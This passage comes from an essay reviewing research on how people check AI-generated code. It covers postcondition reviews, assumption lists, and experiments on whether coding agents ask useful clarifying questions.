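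Even the correct postcondition is incomplete, because it doesn't require the function to return all the shared elements. Participants who accepted it were right by the study's definition, but a reviewer who relied on it alone could approve a function that always returns an empty result.

The comments did not improve accuracy overall, and even exact comments gave no significant benefit over having none. Participants were significantly less accurate with under-specified comments than with exact ones (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.037). They were also more confident with under-specified comments than with no comment (4.25 versus 3.99 out of 5). An under-specified comment can be true but incomplete, and so can a list of assumptions. A list that correctly describes three assumptions but omits a fourth might similarly make a reviewer more confident without improving the review.

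### How programmers reached their judgements

Kaufman and colleagues then asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging postconditions for five of the functions. They identified five strategies, which participants often combined:

- compare each condition in the postcondition with the function or its description;
- follow the logic from beginning to end;
- try an example that the postcondition should accept;
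- look for an example that shows it is wrong;
- rely on intuition.

Comparing conditions worked well when the postcondition omitted a condition that the description mentioned. For a function that checks whether one of three integers is the sum of the other two, a participant quickly noticed that the postcondition didn't require integers. This strategy is less useful for the shared-elements error, because all the expected conditions seem to be present. It would also be less useful for an implicit requirement, because the description wouldn't state it.

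Participants used a counterexample in 18 of the 29 cases where they thought a postcondition was wrong, usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. A counterexample would have exposed the shared-elements error most clearly, but participants tended not to use one until they had begun to doubt the postcondition. They relied partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and 7 of those 12 were wrong.

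The ten participants made only 11 mistakes, although 30 of the 50 postconditions were incorrect. Explaining their reasoning may have made them more careful. But the result isn't directly comparable with the larger experiment, because they also had exact comments every time and the researchers had chosen the five functions for their unusually large or small differences in accuracy.

### What the error rates imply

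Suppose a reviewer reads 100 statements, 20 of which are wrong, and judges them as accurately as the 86 programmers did on average.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct statements | 59 | 21 | 80 |
| Wrong statements | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

About 15% of the accepted statements are still wrong, compared with 20% before the review. The reviewer has also rejected about 21 correct statements, so roughly two-thirds of the rejections are mistakes. More generally, if a share p of the statements is wrong, the share of accepted statements that are wrong is

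0.51p / (0.51p + 0.739(1 − p))

If only 5% of the statements are wrong, review reduces that share to about 3.5%, and more than nine in ten rejections are mistakes. A reviewer who kept finding their objections unfounded might reasonably stop objecting.

These figures hold only if accuracy stays the same when errors are rarer. Half of the postconditions in the experiment were wrong, and people who rarely see an error may accept what they read more readily. Accuracy also varied widely between functions, which the averages don't show. For one function that checks brackets, participants caught 82% of the incorrect postconditions but recognised only 18% of the correct ones. A second reviewer would help most where people make different mistakes, but would probably miss the shared-elements error, as nine in ten people did.

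### Why the two results differ

One possible explanation comes from the shared-elements function, where Lahiri's example and the most frequently missed postcondition both depend on how repeated elements are handled. A user who sees the output [1, 1] for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] can easily object to the extra 1, but a reader of the general statement has to think of lists with a repeated element and then work out what the statement requires. If so, TiCoder would help because it has already found an input that reveals the problem.

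This is plausible, but neither study compared concrete cases with general statements about the same behaviour. People also accept wrong answers when they judge concrete cases. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on spreadsheets, in which people were far more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one. Just seeing the spreadsheet produce values made them more confident in it.

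People may also find it easier to say what they want than to check a claim about code, but this can't explain much of the difference between the two studies, because people in both compared something with a written description. The TiCoder study didn't test this explanation, since its participants worked from a task description that the researchers gave them. The half who gave 3 as the smallest missing number were misapplying someone else's requirement. The distinction could still matter for users with real needs, such as a shop owner who can say whether customers should stay logged in without knowing anything about sessions.

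The measurements differ too. TiCoder's 84% is how often people identified the right program from a short list, after help removing some of the wrong ones. The 49% is how often people rejected a single wrong statement, where guessing would give 50%. The closest comparison is probably the "Hello_world" test, which everyone rejected, but that was one easy case with a handful of participants.

Differences between the participants seem a weaker explanation, since experience had no measurable effect among Kaufman and colleagues' 86 programmers. The TiCoder sample was small, so the size of TiCoder's effect is still very uncertain. The studies give some reason to prefer concrete cases, but only an experiment that presents the same assumption in both forms could show that the form makes the difference.

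### What only the user can decide

Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right, because the user is the only source of their intent. He therefore considers validating specifications the main obstacle to using them. Automated checks can still help by estimating whether a specification is sound, meaning it accepts correct behaviour, and complete, meaning it rejects incorrect behaviour. They estimate soundness by running the specification on examples with known right answers, and completeness by changing those answers and counting how many of the changed answers the specification rejects.

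One example is a specification for finding the elements two lists share, which GPT-4 wrote in Dafny, a language designed for proving programs correct. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and the result to contain no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but automated testing found that an empty list always satisfied it. The corrected version also requires every shared element to appear in the result. Across the full set of specifications, automated checks found three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that human labelling had missed.

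The automated check still needs the right answer for each example. Until someone decides between [2] and [2, 2], the computer can't determine whether a specification that forbids repeats is sound. Lahiri leaves that decision to the user, and TiCoder presents it as a question that many users could answer.

The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment had to assume that the function was right and decide whether a postcondition agreed with it, which a computer could often do better. Running the function on a few random lists with repeated elements would quickly have exposed the error that 90% of them missed. It therefore makes sense to use tests to check whether an assumption list matches the code, and to have reviewers judge whether the assumptions are acceptable. Some assumptions can't be checked by testing the code, such as the assumption that the shop's server will restart only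 at night.

The experiment's low accuracy may overstate how hard it is to use a list that tests have already checked. Neither experiment measured how well users with needs of their own judge what is acceptable, so neither shows that people would do this well.

### When the explanation becomes the whole check

O'Brien and colleagues report that some programmers validate code only by asking the model to explain it. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025), an interview study of researchers, calls this method circular because the explanation comes from the same kind of system as the code. The researchers generally thought they could catch errors, but the study suggests they may be overconfident, since it considers it roughly likely that people miss around 39% of errors.

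Reading a true explanation can still be useful. Someone who wanted to delete every copy of any repeated number from a list would learn that the program keeps one copy of each. But they can't discover that an explanation is false just by reading it. If a model wrongly reports that sessions survive a restart, it may repeat the claim when asked to explain the session code. Similarly, when students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) delegated verification to AI, the models "kept giving similar answers". Several students also accepted information they couldn't fully understand, although they knew it might be wrong.

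*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's advice whether or not the advice was right. An assumption list is itself an explanation, so it may have the same effect on its readers. The paper also mentions that people relied less on wrong advice when they had to engage with the task before seeing the AI's answer, although this took more effort. For instance, an owner could write down what should happen after a restart and only then read the list.

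### The closest existing experiments

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, came close to testing an assumption list with people like the shop owner. They surveyed marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience in programming or data science. A language model wrote and ran code to analyse a company's sales, then explained its methods and results in plain English. The researchers corrected the explanations where necessary so that they described the code fully and accurately. The first two premises, that the description is complete and true, therefore roughly held, leaving open whether people could judge it.

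Ten participants each assessed eight analyses. They were told in the instructions that the AI often made mistakes, and the best three performers earned a bonus. Each flaw was missed by at least one participant, and every participant missed some flaws that could have led to bad decisions. Participants were better at finding faults in what the AI had done than at noticing what it had left out. For example, most did not object when an analysis of sales spikes ignored holidays, even though people in marketing know that holidays affect sales.

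This is a problem for the idea that users only need descriptions they can relate to their own knowledge. The participants had the relevant knowledge but often didn't apply it to an unfamiliar technical method. Likewise, an owner who knows that cafés take an hour to place an order may read that sessions last fifteen minutes and not notice the conflict.

Virk and Liu then tried a format much closer to an assumption list with eighteen new participants. They divided each explanation into separate steps, and for half of the tasks they also gave two alternatives to each decision. Wu's tool similarly gives at least one. In one task, the AI had to find how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of ten people had noticed this in the original format. Eight of nine noticed it when the steps had no alternatives, but only four of nine noticed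 it when they did.

On four other tasks, participants found the most flaws when they saw alternatives. Those flaws weren't directly related to the alternatives, which were often too technical for participants to assess. Virk and Liu suggest that the alternatives may have encouraged people to think more critically in general, but call this early evidence. The samples were very small, and the explanations came from Llama 3.1, a 2024 model. Better-written alternatives might also have worked better.

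In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) tested whether programmers knew what their finished program did. Fourteen participants added features to a conference website, once with an agent that kept a visible list of their design decisions and once with Claude Code. Afterwards, without looking at the code, they described the rules they thought the program followed. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the program let those users open the papers.

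Such mistakes made up 4.7% of the rules participants described when they had the list and 12.1% when they used Claude Code. This suggests that a list of decisions can help people understand a program. But the participants had made the listed decisions themselves by answering the agent's questions, and the result doesn't show whether they would notice a false entry or object to a choice the model had made for them.

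### What a direct experiment would have to measure

An experiment on assumption lists would need to establish what participants want before they see a list, because reading it could change their minds. Asking them what should happen after a server restart would give away the requirement. Researchers could instead ask participants to act for a shop and give them background facts about it, such as how its customers spend an hour on each order, without mentioning sessions. This would be less realistic than using participants' own projects, but the researchers would know which assumptions conflict with the shop's needs.

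The researchers could then vary whether each entry is true and whether it is acceptable, and leave some important assumptions off the list. They would need to record how often participants object to unacceptable entries, how often participants object to harmless ones, and whether participants notice false or missing entries. If the researchers counted only the problems caught, a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score. They could also measure participants' confidence and time to see whether the list leads people to check less carefully, and run hidden tests on the corrected program to see whether the objections led to better code.

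Some participants should review the same program without a list, since an incomplete list might be worse than none. Others should see the same assumptions as concrete cases, such as a customer who returns after 55 minutes and finds an empty basket. This would allow a comparison between cases and general statements, which existing studies lack. The experiment should include both security engineers and shop owners. Most of the entries should be harmless, because people who expect every second entry to be wrong will probably read more suspiciously than they would at work.

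## Asking the user before the code is written

An agent can also ask about a choice before it writes the code. It could ask the shop owner whether it would be acceptable for customers to have to log in again when the server restarts, instead of reporting this afterwards. In Norman's terms, this moves work from the gulf of evaluation to the gulf of execution, because the owner has to help specify the program but no longer has to spot the choice in the finished version.

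The owner still has to check the code, since it may not follow the answers, but the answers give them something definite to compare it with. Asking doesn't help with requirements that no question raised.

### Noticing that something is missing

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested three abilities separately: noticing that a request is incomplete, asking for the missing information, and using the answers. They started with the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which human annotators had judged clear enough to resolve. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a short summary that kept the technical terms but lost most of the detail. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the full issue and the locations of the files to change. If a question went beyond these, it replied that it didn't have the information.

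To test whether agents noticed missing information, the researchers gave each agent either the full issue or the summary and let it decide whether to ask questions. An agent was right if it asked about a summary or went ahead with a full issue, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers also varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions.

| Model | Told it could ask | Told to check that nothing was missing | Told that asking was critical |
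|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Qwen 3 Coder generated no questions, while Llama 3.1 generated questions about almost every issue under the two stronger instructions. Even Claude Sonnet 4 proceeded without a question on 44% of the summaries when the instruction only permitted questions.

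These gaps should have been easy to notice, because the summaries lacked the error messages and code that even vague issues in real projects often contain. An agent that overlooks a missing error message will probably overlook a missing token expiry too. These models are all old now, but *ClarEval* (2026), which tested eleven agents, also concluded that most lack systematic skill at clarification.

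When the instructions required the agents to ask questions, every model resolved significantly more issues with the summary and the user's answers than with the summary alone, by up to 74%. No model did as well as it did with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue performance, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 54%.

The models' questions varied a lot in quality. The two Sonnet models read the project first and then asked about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per issue and got nearly as much information as Qwen 3 Coder did with six. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that a user was unlikely to know, and Llama 3.1 asked questions too general to be much use, such as whether any workarounds existed. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked where a file was, got the answer, then searched the project for it anyway.

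### Questions worth the user's time

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask fewer and better questions. They define a question's value by its task relevance (how much the missing information affects the agent's chance of success) and its answerability (whether the user could realistically supply that information).

To measure relevance, they removed different kinds of information from issues and ran an agent on 700 of the shortened versions. They then used Shapley values, which divide credit among factors, to estimate how much each kind of information contributed to success. A question counted as answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened one did not.

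CLARITI learned from a reward with four equal parts:

r = ¼(r_non-redundancy + r_diversity + r_answerability + r_relevance)

The first part falls when the model asks for something the issue already states, and the second falls when its questions are generic or too similar. The third is the share of questions that are answerable. The fourth is the average weight of the information requested, based on the Shapley values. A set of questions that fails on any of these parts earns nothing, so the model can't get a high score by asking easy questions that the issue already answers.

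They then tested the questions on 250 shortened issues. A simulated user answered them, and the same coding agent attempted the issues each time.

| Source of the questions | Issues resolved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| No questions, but the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI's advantage over GPT-5 was in saving the user's time, since the two differed by only three resolved issues. For an issue about unwanted spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots, a short example and the software versions. GPT-5 asked, among other things, whether the spaces came from "TeX glue", an internal typesetting detail that few users could identify.

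Even so, only about 37% of each model's questions were answerable. A version of CLARITI trained without the answerability reward resolved 24.4% of issues. The researchers conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the information the agent receives. That may partly explain the result, but GPT-5 Nano's questions were no more answerable than that version's and still raised success to 29.6%.

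The weights are a bigger concern for unstated requirements. Information about errors has a weight of 0.340 and expected behaviour only 0.105. This makes sense for bug reports, because an error message can lead an agent straight to the faulty code. But a question about how long the cafés need to stay logged in would concern expected behaviour, and CLARITI asked proportionally fewer questions of that kind than GPT-5 did. A question's value here also depends on whether its answer helps the code pass existing tests, so a question about a need that no test covers would have no measured value, however much it mattered to the user.

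### What remains to check after the answers

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation more like the shop owner's. Its 100 tasks are based on jobs from the freelance site Upwork, for each of which a client paid at least $4,000 for new software. The agent receives an incomplete request, questions a simulated client who knows all the requirements, and then builds the software without further help.

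Li and colleagues identify 512 requirement units, each with its own question and tests. After the conversation with the client, they run the agent twice from the same point. In one run it writes the software, and in the other it answers the questions, so the questions can't give it hints about what to build. This lets them compare what an agent can explain with what it builds.

The researchers also measured how much the conversation helped for two of the smaller models. A task counts as passed only if the software passes every test.

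| Model | Tasks passed without questions | With questions | With the full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions helped a lot, but it did not make up for an incomplete request. The best of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of tasks after asking questions. The agents could ask as many questions as they liked, but when they chose to stop, they had on average obtained complete information about only 33.6% to 53.7% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model.

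The agents' answers were a useful but imperfect guide to whether their software met the requirements. When an agent explained a requirement correctly, its software passed the matching tests 86.3% to 91.3% of the time, depending on the model. When the explanation was wrong or missing, it passed 33.9% to 68.4% of the time.

Depending on the model, the agent correctly explained 31 to 40 of the 512 requirements (6.1% to 7.8%) but wrote software that failed the tests for them. These cases made up a large share of the failures, especially for the best model. Li and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-6 Astra had correctly explained about two-thirds of the requirements it failed to implement, compared with about a third for GPT-5.6 Luna.

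In one of these cases, a program had to report an error if its historical data was malformed, but return empty results if the history was valid but empty. GPT-5.6 Luna explained this rule correctly, but its code began by converting whatever it received into a list. This turned an empty dictionary, which was invalid, into an empty list, which was valid, so the program returned empty results with no error. The agent's explanation of the rule would have reassured a client who asked for it, but trying the program with an empty dictionary would have exposed the fault.

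In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about why code doesn't always reflect the user's answers. They asked agents to rebuild 480 open-source projects from vague requests, which averaged 276 tokens, compared with 6,764 for the full requirements. Each agent could ask a simulated user 16 questions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the test cases.

On 50 of the smaller projects, Peng and colleagues compared vague requests with full requirements. Four of the six models did best with the full requirements. They did worse even when the vague request came with every answer they could have obtained by asking, so poor questioning wasn't the only cause. Peng and colleagues suggest that agents also have trouble organising scattered answers and keeping track of them through a long task.

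Letting GLM-5.1 ask more questions helped only up to a point. It passed 22.9% of test cases with a limit of 8 questions and 37.4% with a limit of 16. With a limit of 24, it recovered more of the hidden requirements but passed only 34.4%. Giving the model examples it could run helped far more. Its pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8% when Peng and colleagues placed files of sample inputs and expected outputs in its workspace. It could already have obtained the same examples by asking, but the files let it test its work straight away.

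This is a good reason to turn answers into tests where possible, as TiCoder does with its questions about examples. If the shop owner says customers should stay logged in after a restart, the agent can write a test for that.

### Questions compared with assumption lists

Wu argues that clarifying questions concern what might matter, whereas an assumption list records what the model decided. An owner who is asked about expiry learns nothing about the finished program, and the answer isn't linked to any particular lines of code. A list can also include choices too odd for anyone to think of asking about, such as not keeping the values in the key-value store.

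In a pilot on 30 tasks, Wu compared several ways of finding the assumptions in generated code. Asking a model what questions it would put to the user before coding gave an F1 of 0.37, while AssumptionMiner's structured prompt gave 0.59. This is weak evidence against asking the user first, because the scoring counted decisions already present in the code. Asking whether customers need to reset forgotten passwords could be the most useful question for the shop, but it would count as an error if the reference list didn't mention password resets.

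Wu also asked the model to list its assumptions without the structured prompt. This scored 0.41, hardly better than the questions, so most of the structured list's advantage seems to have come from the prompt.

The main argument against relying on a list is that it arrives after the work is done. Suppose the program gives each café a single login, and the owner learns from the list that employees can't have their own. Adding separate logins could mean changing the database, the login page and the order history. If the owner only dislikes the wording of an error message, the agent can change it in a moment.

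A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let q be the time a question costs the user, L the time it would take to change the choice later, and p the probability that the model's own choice would be wrong. Asking first then takes less time on average if

q < pL

If a question takes two minutes and adding separate logins later would take five hours, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong choice is above about 0.7%. If the error message would take five minutes to change, the chance has to be above 40%.

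The calculation leaves out the possibility that the owner overlooks an entry in a list, which strengthens the case for asking. It also leaves out the possibility that the owner doesn't know the answer or that the agent fails to follow it, which weakens the case. The model also has to estimate p, and its estimates are likely to be worst for the choices it never considered.

### When agents should ask

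AI developers generally want their models to use both methods. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*).

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that is asked to clean up a user's desktop and deletes all the files. The assistant should consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in details on their own while taking care over real-world side effects. This is similar to weighing p against L, since deleting files is harder to undo than most details are to change. But the shop owner's separate logins show that a choice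 can be hard to reverse without having any immediate side effect.

According to *Handle approvals and user input*, Anthropic's guidance for its coding agent, Claude turns to the user in two situations: when it needs permission for an action, such as deleting files, and when it has a clarifying question, such as which database to use for a new project. Anthropic says clarifying questions arise when a task has several valid approaches and are especially common in plan mode, in which Claude explores a project and prepares a plan. Claude presents these questions with multiple-choice answers.

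Multiple-choice options make a question quicker to answer, but the user still has to understand them. The shop owner who could not judge MD5 could not choose sensibly between two databases either. They could, however, say whether they would accept losing the last hour's orders if the server failed, and the agent could use that answer to choose the database. Writing such a question takes the same kind of knowledge as writing a good entry in an assumption list.

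Asking real users is harder than asking the simulated users in these experiments. The clients in Li and colleagues' study had complete requirements from the start, and a second model checked their replies before the agent saw them. Real users forget things, contradict themselves and discover some of their requirements only when they use the program. They may also choose the first option just to get past the question.

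Questions also interrupt people. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* explains that Claude can ask a question at any point but stops while the question is on the screen. If a user leaves it to work overnight, a question asked five minutes later could leave it idle all night. According to Anthropic, users can avoid this with a setting that refuses such questions, but then the agent has to make the choice itself or leave that part of the work undone.

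Some choices can't come up at the start because they depend on what the agent finds during the work, but asking at that stage has its own problems. When Li and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Luna alternate between asking and coding, it passed 26% of tasks, compared with 49% when it asked everything first. For GLM-5.3 Flash, alternating lowered the pass rate from 39% to 13%. Li and colleagues suggest the agents may have confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. They tested only two models this way, and stronger ones might cope better.

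But an agent can't always ask everything first. In the original Upwork conversations, an average of 69.2% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the recorded period, and the rest came up later. An agent moving the shop's customers to the new login system might find that two cafés share an email address. It could keep both accounts, record this in its list of assumptions and carry on, because the owner can easily merge them later. Before merging them itself, it should stop and ask, because separating the two cafés' orders afterwards might be impossible.
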